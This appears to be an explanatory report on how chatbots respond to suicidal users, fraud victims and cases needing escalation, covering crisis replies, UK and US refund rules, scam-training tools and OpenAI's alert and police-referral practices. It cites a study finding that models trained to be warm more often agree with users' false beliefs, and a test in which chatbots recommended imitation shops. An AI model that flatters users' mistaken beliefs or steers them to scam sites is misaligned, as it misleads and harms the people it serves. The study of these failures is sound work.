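**Naming the distress.** Shah and colleagues treat naming the danger as part of a minimally adequate reply, and Judd and colleagues warn that leaving it out can seem to play the problem down. But someone who has only hinted may not be ready to hear the word "suicidal", and the chatbot may have misread them. Clinicians in *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) agreed on only 75.1% of judgements about whether a reply had recognised the distress, apparently because some expected the reply to name the distress and others accepted a reply that acted on it. A sensible rule is for the chatbot to name what the user has named. If the user has only hinted,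 it can repeat the details that caused concern and ask what they mean.

When a user might harm themselves soon, the chatbot should give a hotline number in its first reply, after a sentence or two of acknowledgement. The user may close the app after one reply, so a number given later may never reach them, but a number given before any sign of understanding can look like an attempt to get rid of them. When the danger is uncertain, the chatbot can ask first while a banner shows the number. Someone who is just having a bad week doesn't need a suicide hotline.

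### Less detail for patients than for clinicians

People in distress also ask what treatment might help, and a chatbot's answer depends partly on who seems to be asking. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, audited 41 models from eight developers. They wrote 19 cases, including depression, panic disorder and recent bereavement, each in the voice of a clinician, a caregiver and the patient. They asked every model five questions about each version, repeated each question three times, and collected 35,055 replies.

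The models advised consulting a professional in 95% of replies to patients and caregivers, compared with 66% of replies to clinicians. Many answered clinicians as a colleague might, while patients got simpler and more cautious advice. When a question about binge-eating disorder didn't mention medication, models recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only drug with US approval for the condition, in 92% of replies to clinicians but 18% of replies to patients.

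Some of this caution is reasonable, because a patient cannot prescribe a drug and may have misidentified the condition. The clinician also named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that had one, while the patient named it in only seven, so the missing diagnosis may partly explain the difference in the models' replies. The researchers did not define correct answers, and human coders often disagreed about whether a reply advised seeing a professional. Still, a patient who never hears that a treatment exists cannot ask a doctor about it. A chatbot can name the main options, explain that a doctor has to check whether they are suitable, and leave out the dose.

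### When warmth turns into agreement

A warm reply can go wrong by accepting everything the user believes. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared ordinary models with versions given extra training to be warm. When users stated a false belief, the warm versions' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when users also expressed emotion. The test used questions with factual answers, so it didn't measure agreement with hopelessness, but the same tendency would be dangerous there. Someone who writes "Nobody would miss me" is expressing pain and also making a claim, and a chatbot that replies "That makes complete sense" endorses both.

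To avoid this, the chatbot can respond to the feeling and treat the conclusion as the user's belief. By saying "It sounds very lonely to feel that nobody would miss you", it acknowledges the loneliness without agreeing that nobody would miss the user. It can then say briefly that it doesn't share that belief. A long argument is likely to make the user defend the belief, and under the protocol from Goel and colleagues, models should not talk people out of their feelings.

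A chatbot should also acknowledge the feeling without endorsing the belief when a user has a delusion. If a user writes that the neighbours are broadcasting their thoughts, the chatbot can say that this must be frightening and that it has no reason to think the neighbours can do it. It can ask whether the user feels safe and has been sleeping, and suggest telling someone they trust. Asking how the broadcasts work would treat them as real and might help the user build up the belief. Flatly calling the user delusional could end the conversation before they accept any help.

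### A worked reply

Suppose the dog's owner lives in the United States and the chatbot has asked how they are feeling. The owner answers, "Just tired. I've thought it through and they'll all be better off without me." The table compares a poor reply with a better one, sentence by sentence.

| Poor reply | Better reply | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry. After all you've carried, it makes sense that you see it that way." | "You sound worn out, and I'm glad you told me. I don't think they'd be better off without you." | The sympathy remains, but the reply no longer supports the user's conclusion. |
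| "I hope you're not thinking of doing anything drastic." | "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" | The user can answer a plain question, while the first version invites them to say no. |
| "Please reach out to a mental health professional." | "If you might act on it, call 911 now. You can also call or text 988 at any hour, free." | The user has somewhere to turn immediately and doesn't have to search. |
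| "Try to get some rest tonight." | "Is there someone who could come and sit with you now?" | Rest would leave the user alone, and the chatbot cannot be in the room. |
| "I can't discuss this any further." | "The note to your sister can wait. You can keep writing here while you decide whom to call." | The conversation stays open, and the chatbot doesn't help with what may be a farewell note. |

In the better reply, the chatbot asks about suicide early because the user hasn't yet mentioned it. It gives the crisis numbers in the same message because the user has rehomed the dog, put their papers in order and described themselves as a burden. If the user answers "yes, tonight", the next message should be even shorter and focus on calling 911 and getting someone to come over. If the user answers "no, I just feel useless", the chatbot can slow down and ask what has happened, but it should find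 out what the note is for before helping to write it.

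## Advising a user who has been defrauded

A user who has just paid a scammer usually needs to contact their bank before discussing what happened, because the bank may still be able to stop the payment. The steps below are in order of urgency.

1. Stop paying, and stop replying to the scammer.
2. Call the bank or other payment company on a number the user already trusts.
3. Secure any account or device the scammer may have reached.
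4. Keep the evidence.
5. Report the crime.
6. Claim a refund.
7. Watch for recovery scams, in which someone offers to get the money back for a fee.

Seven steps are too many for one message to a frightened person, so the first reply should concentrate on the first two and leave most of the rest until the user has spoken to the bank. The bank's number should come from the back of the card or the bank's own app, because a number in a recent text or call log may connect the user to the scammer.

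The third step becomes urgent if the scammer has a password, a one-time code or remote control of a device. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) warns that criminals who take over an account can make 50 or more transfers at once, to accounts at several banks. In this situation, the user should call the bank from a different phone, ask it to block the account, and change passwords only on a device the scammer cannot see.

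The user can wait until after the call to gather evidence, but shouldn't delete the chat with the scammer. The Columbus Banner Press reprints the FBI's list of what to write down: the name the scammer used, how and when they made contact, how the user paid, where the money went, and a full account of what happened.

### Why the first hours matter

Scammers move stolen money on quickly. The US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, is most likely to recover a fraudulent wire transfer if law enforcement hears about it within 72 hours (FinCEN, 2026). Seventy-two hours is an outer limit, since Brian Glick's money was out of reach within hours. Reporting the fraud within the first hour is a sensible target, but it isn't a measured cut-off, because official figures don't show how the chances of recovery fall from one hour to the next.

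The best figures on stopping payments come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). When a complaint meets IC3's criteria, its recovery team asks the bank that received the money to freeze it, and can send a second request if the money has moved to another account. The table combines figures from the annual report and the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. The loss for transfers abroad is the difference between the two published totals.

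| Transfers in 2025 | Cases | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the US | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| Abroad | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| All | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

One case shows why a victim should file a complaint as well as call the bank. In August 2025, home buyers wired more than $449,000 to someone posing as their attorneys. They told their bank, and their real attorneys tried the receiving bank without success. After the buyers complained to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), its team learned that the whole sum was still in the account and on hold.

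A chatbot should not quote the 58% figure to an ordinary user. IC3 receives nearly 3,000 complaints a day, and the figure covers fewer than one in 250 of them. The average attempted theft in those cases was almost $300,000. A freeze also doesn't guarantee that the victim gets the money back.

### How the payment method changes the advice

The way the user paid determines whom they should call and what they can reasonably hope for.

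| Payment | Whom to call first | What to ask for | Chance of getting money back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The card issuer | Block the card and dispute the payment | Very good if someone else used the card, less certain if the user paid |
| UK bank transfer | The user's bank | Try to stop the money and open a refund claim | Good if the payment falls under the refund rules |
| US bank transfer | The user's bank, then IC3 | A recall of the money | Depends heavily on speed |
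| Cryptocurrency | The exchange (the trading company) the user paid through | Stop any pending transfer and flag the destination | Poor |
| Gift card | The company that issued the card | Freeze any balance that remains | Poor once the scammer has used the code |

If the fraud involved a card, the chatbot should ask who made the payment. British law protects people whose card details a criminal has used, and customers get a full refund in more than 98% of unauthorised fraud cases, according to Credit Connect's *£629.3m stolen by fraudsters in 2025*. Someone who paid by card for goods that never arrived has to dispute the payment instead.

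For a US bank transfer, the FBI advises victims to ask their bank for a recall or reversal, together with a "hold harmless" letter or letter of indemnity, in which one party agrees to cover another's losses if the recall proves mistaken. They should then file a complaint with IC3, including full transaction details, whatever the amount. FinCEN asks victims not to contact it directly, so a chatbot that refers them there delays them when time is short.

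A user who paid with gift cards should keep the cards and receipts, because the issuer will need the card number to find the balance. The user in F-Secure's test who was reading out codes from 20 cards could still have protected any card whose code they hadn't yet read out.

### Refund rights in three countries

The UK has an unusually strong refund right for people whom scammers trick into making a bank transfer. It applies to individuals, very small businesses and charities that pay another UK account through Faster Payments or CHAPS, the two systems that carry such transfers. The main terms come from the PSR's *APP fraud reimbursement protections*, a guide by the Payment Systems Regulator:

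| Question | UK rule |
|---|---|
| How much can the victim claim? | Up to £85,000, though a bank may choose to pay more |
| How long do they have? | 13 months |
| When should the bank pay? | Within five business days, or 35 if it needs more information |
| Can the bank deduct anything? | Up to £100, at its own choice |
| When can it refuse? | If the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent |

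Vulnerable customers don't pay the £100 excess, and the bank cannot refuse their claims because they were grossly negligent. If a bank refuses a claim, the victim can take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against financial firms for free.

According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *APP fraud and other scams involving authorised payments or withdrawals*, the reimbursement rules exclude payments by card, cash or cryptocurrency, payments abroad, and payments to an account that the customer controls. Which? (2026), a British consumer group, says that transfers within the same bank are also excluded. The 13-month time limit for claims runs from the last payment in the scam.

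These exclusions explain why official refund rates differ so much. PSR (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of the money in claims that qualified between October 2024 and March 2026, and that firms closed 82% of claims within five business days. But only 301,500 of 438,300 claims qualified. An independent evaluation by Frontier Economics, which the PSR published in July 2026, put the refund rate at 97% for qualifying claims and 65% for all claims. Business Quarter reports that, in UK Finance's wider figures for the first half of 2026, firms also returned 65% of the money, or £205.7 million.

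Research for the regulator found that around half of the victims who got nothing back had never tried to claim, mainly because they didn't know they could (PSR, 2025). A chatbot can help a British user a good deal just by mentioning the right to claim. It also has to keep up with the rules, which may change. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027, and the 13-month limit is among the points under discussion.

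US law strongly protects customers against payments they did not authorise. *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (Alashwali, Mysuru Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2024) explains that a customer who reports an unauthorised electronic transfer within two business days is liable for no more than $50. Customers who report it later can be liable for more. This limit generally doesn't help someone who was deceived into sending the money themselves. They can ask for a recall, but they have no general right to a refund like the British one.

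Refund rules can differ even between neighbouring countries. In Ireland, EU law gives customers up to 13 months to report a payment they did not authorise, but no general right to a refund for one that a scammer talked them into. The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams* covers a Central Bank of Ireland review from 4 December 2026, which found that these scams cost €74.8 million and made up more than 45% of payment fraud by value. The regulator wants firms to investigate more clearly, trace missing money better and leave fewer victims out of pocket. The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026) reports that the share of people in Ireland who said they had been defrauded rose from 3.9% in 2019 to more than 10% by 2025. An Irish user should still call the bank and ask for the money back, but a chatbot would be wrong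 to promise them £85,000 of cover.

### A reply to the user who sent £4,000

Suppose the customer with the "safe account" contacts a general assistant an hour after paying. They write that they have sent £4,000 by bank transfer and add, "I'm such an idiot." A good first reply might be:

> You're not an idiot. These callers are practised at sounding like a bank. Please call your real bank now, on the number on the back of your card, and say: "An hour ago a scammer got me to send £4,000 by bank transfer. Please try to stop it." Don't send anything else or answer the people who called you. If you gave them a code or let them into your phone or computer, tell the bank that first, and call from a different phone. The bank may be able to stop the payment. If it can't, you may be able to claim the money back. I'll help with the next steps after the call.

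The reply first addresses the user's insult to themselves because shame can stop them from calling the bank. In the research that Chanenson and colleagues review, shame and self-blame are among the main reasons people don't report scams. Two short sentences of consolation are enough for now, since more would take up time the bank needs to act.

The suggested wording for the call to the bank saves the user from deciding where to begin. It gives the person answering the facts they need most, which are that this was a scam, that the money went by bank transfer, and that it happened an hour ago. The chatbot doesn't ask questions before telling the user to call, because no answer would change that advice. It says "may" about both the payment and the refund because it doesn't know where the money went. If the "safe account" is at the user's own bank or abroad, the refund rules don't apply.

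When the user returns, the chatbot can ask what the bank said and whether the scammer obtained any codes or passwords. It can then explain that the refund would be £3,900 if the payment qualifies and the bank deducts the full £100. MBNA's *How to make a claim* gives a similar example of a £900 refund on a £1,000 claim.

The user should also tell the police through Report Fraud on 0300 123 2040, or call 101 in Scotland. Report Fraud runs a specialist support service for victims too. Before the conversation ends, the chatbot should add a warning such as: "Someone may offer to recover your money for a fee. That will be another scam, even if they know exactly what you lost."

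**If the user paid in cryptocurrency**, they should first contact the exchange through its own app or website and ask it to stop the transfer if it is still pending and to flag the receiving address. They should also tell their bank if they bought the currency by bank transfer or card. The chatbot should leave out the sentence about claiming the money back, because the user has usually moved pounds to their own account at the exchange and then sent cryptocurrency from it, and the UK rules cover neither step. If they sent pounds directly to a scammer's UK bank account, they may still be able to claim.

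The chatbot could truthfully say instead, "I can't tell you whether you'll get the money back, but contacting the exchange now gives you the best chance." The warning about recovery scams should move into the first reply, because criminals target people who have lost cryptocurrency. ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, reports that IC3 received more than 10,500 complaints about recovery scams in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion. Some scammers posed as law firms and others as IC3 staff.

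**If the user says that life is not worth living**, their safety comes before the money:

> I'm glad you told me. What they did to you was cruel, and you don't have to deal with it alone. Are you thinking about killing yourself? If you might act on it, call 999 now. You can also call Samaritans free on 116 123, day or night. Is there someone with you, or someone you could ring? They could call the bank while you get some support.

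If a user who has been defrauded may be at risk of suicide, someone else can call the bank while the user gets support. The chatbot should not offer a refund as a reason to stay alive, because the refund may not come. If the user says that they are safe and not thinking of suicide, the chatbot can help them make the call themselves, and acting on the loss may bring some relief.

Suicidal thoughts after fraud are common enough that chatbots should be designed to handle them. In 2025, the FBI's Operation Level Up told 3,780 people that they were victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud and referred 38 of them, or 1%, for suicide intervention. Someone who lost only a small sum may still be distressed. Alashwali and colleagues surveyed 150 American victims of card fraud and found no relationship between the sum lost and the psychological impact.

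### When the user does not accept that it is a scam

In 2025, 78% of the people Operation Level Up contacted did not know they were being scammed. UK Finance says victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise they are being defrauded. A chatbot may therefore do the most good by persuading the user to delay the next payment, even if it cannot convince them that day that it is a scam.

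Tan, See and Kok (2025), in *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, attribute users' resistance to warnings to anchoring, the tendency to hold on to a first impression. Once someone has decided that the person messaging them is genuine, they interpret later doubts in that person's favour. Telling them outright "This is a scam" encourages them to defend the relationship. Tan and colleagues suggest continuing to show the user credible evidence that doesn't fit the first impression.

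A chatbot can make a prediction that the user can check. If a trading site has blocked a user's withdrawal, the chatbot might say: "I think this is a scam, and I may not be able to convince you. If I'm right, they'll ask for a tax or fee before releasing your money, then another. Would you hold off paying until you've checked the firm with the financial regulator?" The chatbot gives its view honestly, and the user can test it without first admitting a mistake. The chatbot should also say that the site could still be a scam even if no fee appears.

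Frightening the user may not help. Chanenson and colleagues cite research on migrant workers in which more exposure to anti-scam messages didn't improve their ability to judge the risk, while less fear and more confidence in their own response improved their skills. The chatbot can suggest a manageable step, such as calling a relative before paying or asking the bank to look at the transfer.

If the user still intends to pay, the chatbot should not help with the payment or with a cover story for the bank. It can explain why and offer to look at the next message the user receives.

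### Tools for practising against scammers

Tan and colleagues built a tool for people chatting with a possible scammer. A language model privately shows the user what a scammer would probably say next, along with a score for how likely a scam is. If the other person's reply closely matches the prediction, the user has a reason to be suspicious.

In a test of the idea, 78 people each judged four scam conversations and four genuine ones. Those without help were right 89.6% of the time, and those with help 95.2%. Most of the benefit came from a job scam, which only 64% recognised unaided. The other three scams were so easy that 94–99% got them right without help. People under 25 did worse on the job scam than those aged 25 to 44, and were much less likely to find the predictions useful.

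The tool had an unrealistic advantage in this test. The researchers wrote its predictions by paraphrasing what each person said next, and set the scores knowing which conversations were scams. The result shows that people do better when the tool gives them the right answer. A working system would sometimes be wrong, and the study cannot show how many users would then trust a scammer because of a low score.

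*ScamPilot* (Hoffman, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has people practise advising the target of a scam. One language model plays a scammer pretending to be a relative, and another plays a trusting target. The user reads their conversation and advises the target six times as the scammer builds trust, applies pressure and asks for something valuable.

The researchers randomly assigned 150 American adults to a quiz, the advice exercise, both, or a control version about an unrelated type of fraud. Everyone then judged 12 screenshots, half of them scams, and said how they would respond in eight written situations. Higher scores in the table are better.

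| Version | Scam screenshots (−18 to 18) | Genuine screenshots (−18 to 18) | Scam situations (4 to 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 9.3 | 1.4 | 24.9 |
| Quiz | 6.8 | 1.0 | 26.0 |
| Advice | 11.2 | −2.3 | 27.0 |
| Quiz and advice | 10.1 | 0.3 | 26.9 |

Hoffman and colleagues report that combining the quiz with advice improved scam recognition by 8%. That figure matches the results for the written situations, where the combined group scored 26.9 and the control group scored 24.9. On the screenshots, the combined group did not score significantly higher than the control group, and the only significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons was between advice alone and the quiz alone.

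The advice group also scored lowest on genuine screenshots. The differences between groups weren't statistically significant, but the groups averaged fewer than 40 people, so the study could easily have missed a real increase in suspicion. Confidence was a poor guide to skill, since the quiz group gave its version the highest effectiveness rating but recognised the fewest scam screenshots.

Neither study measured money saved. Participants knew they were in a test, had no savings at stake and faced no scammer who had spent weeks winning their trust. To show that practice prevents losses, researchers would have to follow many people for months and compare their actual losses. The evidence for the UK refund policy is closer to that standard, because Frontier Economics estimates that the policy reduced losses by £73 million a year. For now, practice tools are a reasonable way to educate people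 before a scam, but they are a poor use of time for someone who paid an hour ago.

### How a reply can make things worse

Well-meant advice can sound like blame. "Always check who you're paying" is sound guidance for later, but soon after the loss it reads as a reproach. Labels can also hurt. Chanenson and colleagues avoid the word "victim" in their paper because critics associate it with weakness, and people can come to see themselves that way. The chatbot can write "they deceived you" instead.

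Someone who hears that 97% of victims get a refund, but not that the figure covers only qualifying claims, may spend money they no longer have and more readily believe the next caller who promises to recover it. A chatbot should never recommend a paid recovery service or suggest searching for one, which is how Chris Scott lost money a second time. Someone who claims to be from an official body may also be a fraudster. The site menu on the PSR's *Open letters* page links to a warning about fraudsters who pose as the regulator's employees.

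Contact details go out of date even on official pages. Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud as the reporting service for England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 4 December 2025 (Report Fraud, 2025), yet the PSR's guide to refunds still lists Action Fraud. This does little harm because the old service redirects people to the new one, but a user sent to a fraud line that has closed without a redirect may lose critical time.

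A link can even take the user to another criminal. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) summarises *The Verge*'s account of a test by the company Podqi, in which chatbots answered shopping questions about roughly 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there, 34% made no comment and only 9% warned the shopper away.

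The test covered shopping, so it did not measure how often chatbots give defrauded users a bad link. But more of the errors came from questions about smaller brands and regional websites, and a request for a small bank's local fraud page is similar. Developers should have chatbots take reporting numbers and links from a list that a person checks regularly, rather than from a fresh web search. For contacting the bank, the number on the back of the card is safer than any link.

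## When and how to bring in a person

Escalation is any step that takes a case beyond the chatbot's own reply. The dog's owner may need someone with them tonight, and the customer who sent £4,000 needs a bank employee who can try to stop the payment. A general assistant can't provide either kind of help, but it can help both people reach someone who can.

### Six ways to bring in a person

The table lists the steps from least to most intrusive. Counsellors on the 988 crisis line must use the least invasive step that can keep the person safe, and chatbot companies could sensibly adopt the same rule.

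| Step | When to use it | Who decides | What the other person learns | Does the user consent? | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | Outside help would be useful | The user | Nothing until the user makes contact | Yes | Suggest a second service |
| Help in making contact | The user is willing but stuck | The user | Whatever the user chooses to send | Yes | Try the next person or service together |
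| Warm transfer | The user wants a person now, or money is moving | The user and the receiving team | A short summary that the user has checked | Yes | Keep the chat open and offer a call-back |
| Message to a trusted contact or parent | There is a serious concern about self-harm | Company staff | That there is a concern, but not the chat | Adults agree in advance | Try a second contact, if there is one |
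| Review by company staff | Software detects possible serious harm | Software, then staff | The relevant messages | Only by accepting the company's terms | Don't hold back the crisis reply |
| Emergency services or police | Life is in immediate danger | Senior trained staff | Who and where the person is, and the danger | Ask first if there is time | Try another emergency contact point |

A referral suits most users because it leaves them in control, but chatbots don't always offer even that. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. Chatbots did much better in the audit by Nepal and colleagues, but the simulated user in that audit disclosed suicidal thoughts at the start.

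Some users want help but can't start the conversation. The chatbot can offer to draft the first message to a friend or helpline, such as "I've been having thoughts of suicide and I don't know how to talk about it." It can also put a call button in the reply. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) announced plans for one-click access to emergency services. OpenAI was also considering a network of licensed professionals people could reach through ChatGPT, which would make a warm transfer possible.

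In a warm transfer, the summary should contain what the next person needs to know. For example, "Has thought about suicide this week, says she hasn't hurt herself today, is alone and can't talk aloud" lets a counsellor carry on, whereas "User may be suicidal" would force the user to start again. The user should see the summary before the chatbot sends it, because it may contain a mistake or something they don't want to share. The chatbot should also stay in the conversation until a person replies, since a crisis line can take several minutes to answer a text.

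### Whether people use the services they are given

Many people who receive a referral never follow it up. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* includes a study of 376 callers to the American crisis line that preceded 988. Of the suicidal or crisis callers whom counsellors referred to mental health care, 44% used it. Those callers had already phoned a stranger for help, so the figure may well be lower for people who have only typed to a chatbot. Google shows helpline numbers above the results of suicide-related searches, but *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec’s Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* reports no known published data on whether this affects the use of helplines.

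The first trial to test a remedy in an app used Koko, a service where people post about their troubles and other users reply. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, describes how 39,450 new users were randomly assigned to two versions of the app in 2017. Software identified 1,580 of them as possibly in crisis, with human moderators helping in the less certain cases. All 1,580 saw a list of crisis services. One group then used the app as usual, while KokoBot asked the other group how likely they were to use the services.

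Only 21.8% answered "very likely". The rest saw a menu of possible reasons for not making contact, and could tap one to read a short reply. They most often chose these:

| Reason for not using a crisis service | Share of reluctant users |
|---|---|
| They were only looking for a chat | 53.1% |
| They feared a call to the police | 42.5% |
| They found their thoughts too intense to share | 30.7% |
| They distrusted professionals | 19.7% |
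| They had no phone | 13.7% |

An app asked some users extra questions and replied to their answers. People who feared the police, for example, read that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases. Among those who answered a follow-up about five hours later, 48.9% of the group that got the extra questions and replies had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the others. That is roughly one more person using a service for every 11 who got the extra help.

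But nearly 59% didn't answer the follow-up. If none of them used a service, the shares fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, a difference of one person in every 23. The results also rely on self-reports, and Morris co-founded Koko. Even so, a short exchange takes very little time, so a benefit of this size would be worth having.

The trial also shows why a chatbot shouldn't take a first refusal or denial as final. Of the people who said they were unlikely to use a service, 43.3% later reported using one. So did 40.7% of those who had told KokoBot they weren't in crisis.

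Two later trials reached different results:

| Trial | Extra help | Usual response | Outcome | Extra help | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), in *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* | One-minute enhanced crisis response | The 988 number | Said they used the resources given | 78.0% | 38.6% |
| Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* | Message tailored to the person's reason for not calling | General advice | Clicked a link to the helpline | 33.1% | 35.7% |

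The difference in the first of these trials is striking, and users who got the enhanced response also felt less hopeless ten minutes later than those who got only the number. But the difference was in use of "the resources provided", so it doesn't show that twice as many people called 988.

The Dutch trial recruited people who had taken a self-test on a helpline's website, had severe suicidal thoughts and were reluctant to contact the helpline. It recorded what people clicked, which is more reliable than what they say they did, and found no benefit from the tailored message. But people who received the message rated themselves slightly more likely to contact the helpline later.

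The Dutch result may differ from Koko's because Van der Burgt and colleagues asked both groups why they didn't want to talk to a counsellor, while only the treatment group in the Koko trial got such questions. Being asked may help people more than the reply they get. Jaroszewski and colleagues raise the same possibility about their own trial, which found no link between the type of reason people explored and whether they used a service. The reasons also differed between the trials. The most common in the Dutch trial was "I don't think that my problems are serious enough", which KokoBot was designed not to challenge because it had no way of checking whether the person was wrong.

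Chatbots should therefore ask what is stopping the user from contacting someone and explain how to make contact in the same message. Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots rarely ask this. If the user fears that the police will come, the chatbot should answer honestly. It can say that crisis lines rarely send anyone and that they try to agree a plan with the caller first, but it can't promise that nobody will come.

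### Alerts to someone the user trusts

An alert can reach a person who would worry about the user but doesn't know that anything is wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional alert for adults, which works like this:

1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings, and that person has a week to accept.
2. If software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin.
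3. Trained staff review the situation, and OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
4. If they share the concern, the contact gets an email, text message or app notification. It says that self-harm came up in a worrying way, asks them to check in and links to advice on how to do so. It contains no part of the chat.

The warning in the second step respects the user's choice and may prompt them to speak to the contact themselves. Consent given in advance is also valuable because it lets people choose a suitable contact while they are well. Someone with an abusive partner, for example, would not want the company to choose that partner as their contact.

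The design has gaps, though. An hour is too long for someone who may act tonight, so the reply still needs to include an emergency number. The user can name only one person, who may be asleep. Users also have to set up the feature before they need it. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that the setup may be difficult for someone in crisis. ChatGPT could offer it after a conversation about ordinary stress, when the user has more patience for the setup.

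Teenagers get a different arrangement. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, alerts are on by default. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, three things can trigger one:

- trained reviewers identify a serious concern about self-harm
- they identify behaviour that may point to disordered eating
- OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about violence

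The parent learns the type of concern but can't read the conversation. Either side can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does it, the parent gets a notification, which may be a useful sign, but the alerts stop. They also stop when the account moves to the adult version at 18, when many young people leave home. ChatGPT could suggest naming a trusted contact at that point.

OpenAI warns that alerts may take a few hours to start working after accounts are linked. This might explain some of the results from the Youth AI Safety Institute, whose testers used newly linked accounts and received no alerts. If so, the settings page should tell parents when alerts become active, since a parent may link the accounts because they are worried that day.

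Some parents will respond badly to an alert, and a few are the reason for the distress. A short message with no transcript limits the harm, since it doesn't reveal what the teenager said about home, sexuality or anything else. Reviewers should still check whether the conversation describes abuse by the parent. If it does, a child protection helpline is a safer choice.

### Review by staff and reports to the police

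Human review filters out false alarms before the company contacts anyone, which matters because most alarms about rare dangers are false. At Koko, three moderators independently judged each uncertain post, and they took only 77 seconds on average. But they only had to decide whether a short post showed a possible crisis, and if they decided it did, the user received a private message. Staff who may alert a relative or the police have more to read and consider.

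OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what happens after software detects possible violence. Trained staff read the message alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, close the account or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations suggest an imminent and credible risk to other people, even if the user hasn't stated a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

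OpenAI treats danger to the user differently from danger to others. In August 2025, it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Its 2026 account of police referrals again covers only harm to others. It has considered an exception for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* said the company was working out when to contact emergency services, for example if a life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent. The current help page tells parents to call emergency services themselves.

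Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not say which countries the reports went to, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, so over 200 reports in three months suggests a high threshold for reporting, but nobody outside the company can tell how many were justified. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 and every six months after that. These would be much more useful if they included the number of cases staff reviewed, the number they reported and what happened next.

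A referral decision can go wrong in either direction. In June 2025, OpenAI's software detected an account belonging to the person who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Staff closed the account but did not tell the police. OpenAI later explained in a letter to a Canadian minister that staff had not found credible and imminent planning. A lower threshold might have led the police to the attacker, but many people who never intended to hurt anyone would also have been reported to them. A single missed case can't show where the threshold should be.

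In the other case, OpenAI passed information to the FBI about a farmer in Brazil who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. The FBI forwarded it to the Brazilian government, and the man spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. Rijo reports that the man's lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, investigators could not see what he was responding to. When a company reports someone, it should include enough of both sides of the conversation for an investigator to judge what the person meant.

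### Sending help without consent

The case for intervening is strongest when nobody else knows about the danger. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, but thought her job search was the cause. She later died. An optional alert might not have helped, since someone who hides their thoughts from everyone close to them may not name one of those people as a contact.

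Guidance for people who run online communities also supports intervention. 988 Lifeline's *Safety Processes on Social Media* tells them not to act as clinicians, but to call 911 if they believe someone is at imminent risk of suicide. A forum moderator following this advice would call for help in cases where a reviewer at OpenAI, reading the same words, would not.

However, an unexpected police visit can frighten someone already in crisis, and it can turn violent, particularly if the person has a weapon or believes the officers mean them harm. A chatbot company is also badly placed to send help, because it may have no address for the user, or an old one that could send officers to the wrong home. A crisis centre has a counsellor on the line who can keep talking to the person until help arrives.

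Users may also stop talking. Among reluctant Koko users, 42.5% didn't want the police called, and Jaroszewski and colleagues cite research in which about 40% of suicidal callers to crisis lines named fear of hospital as a barrier to getting care. These figures concern crisis services, so they only suggest how chatbot users would react, but the harm could easily be large. In the earlier example of 1,500 people at risk, a detector that misses 5% would miss 75 people. If fear of the police led one in ten to say nothing, the chatbot would miss 150, and they wouldn't get the gentle question or the helpline either.

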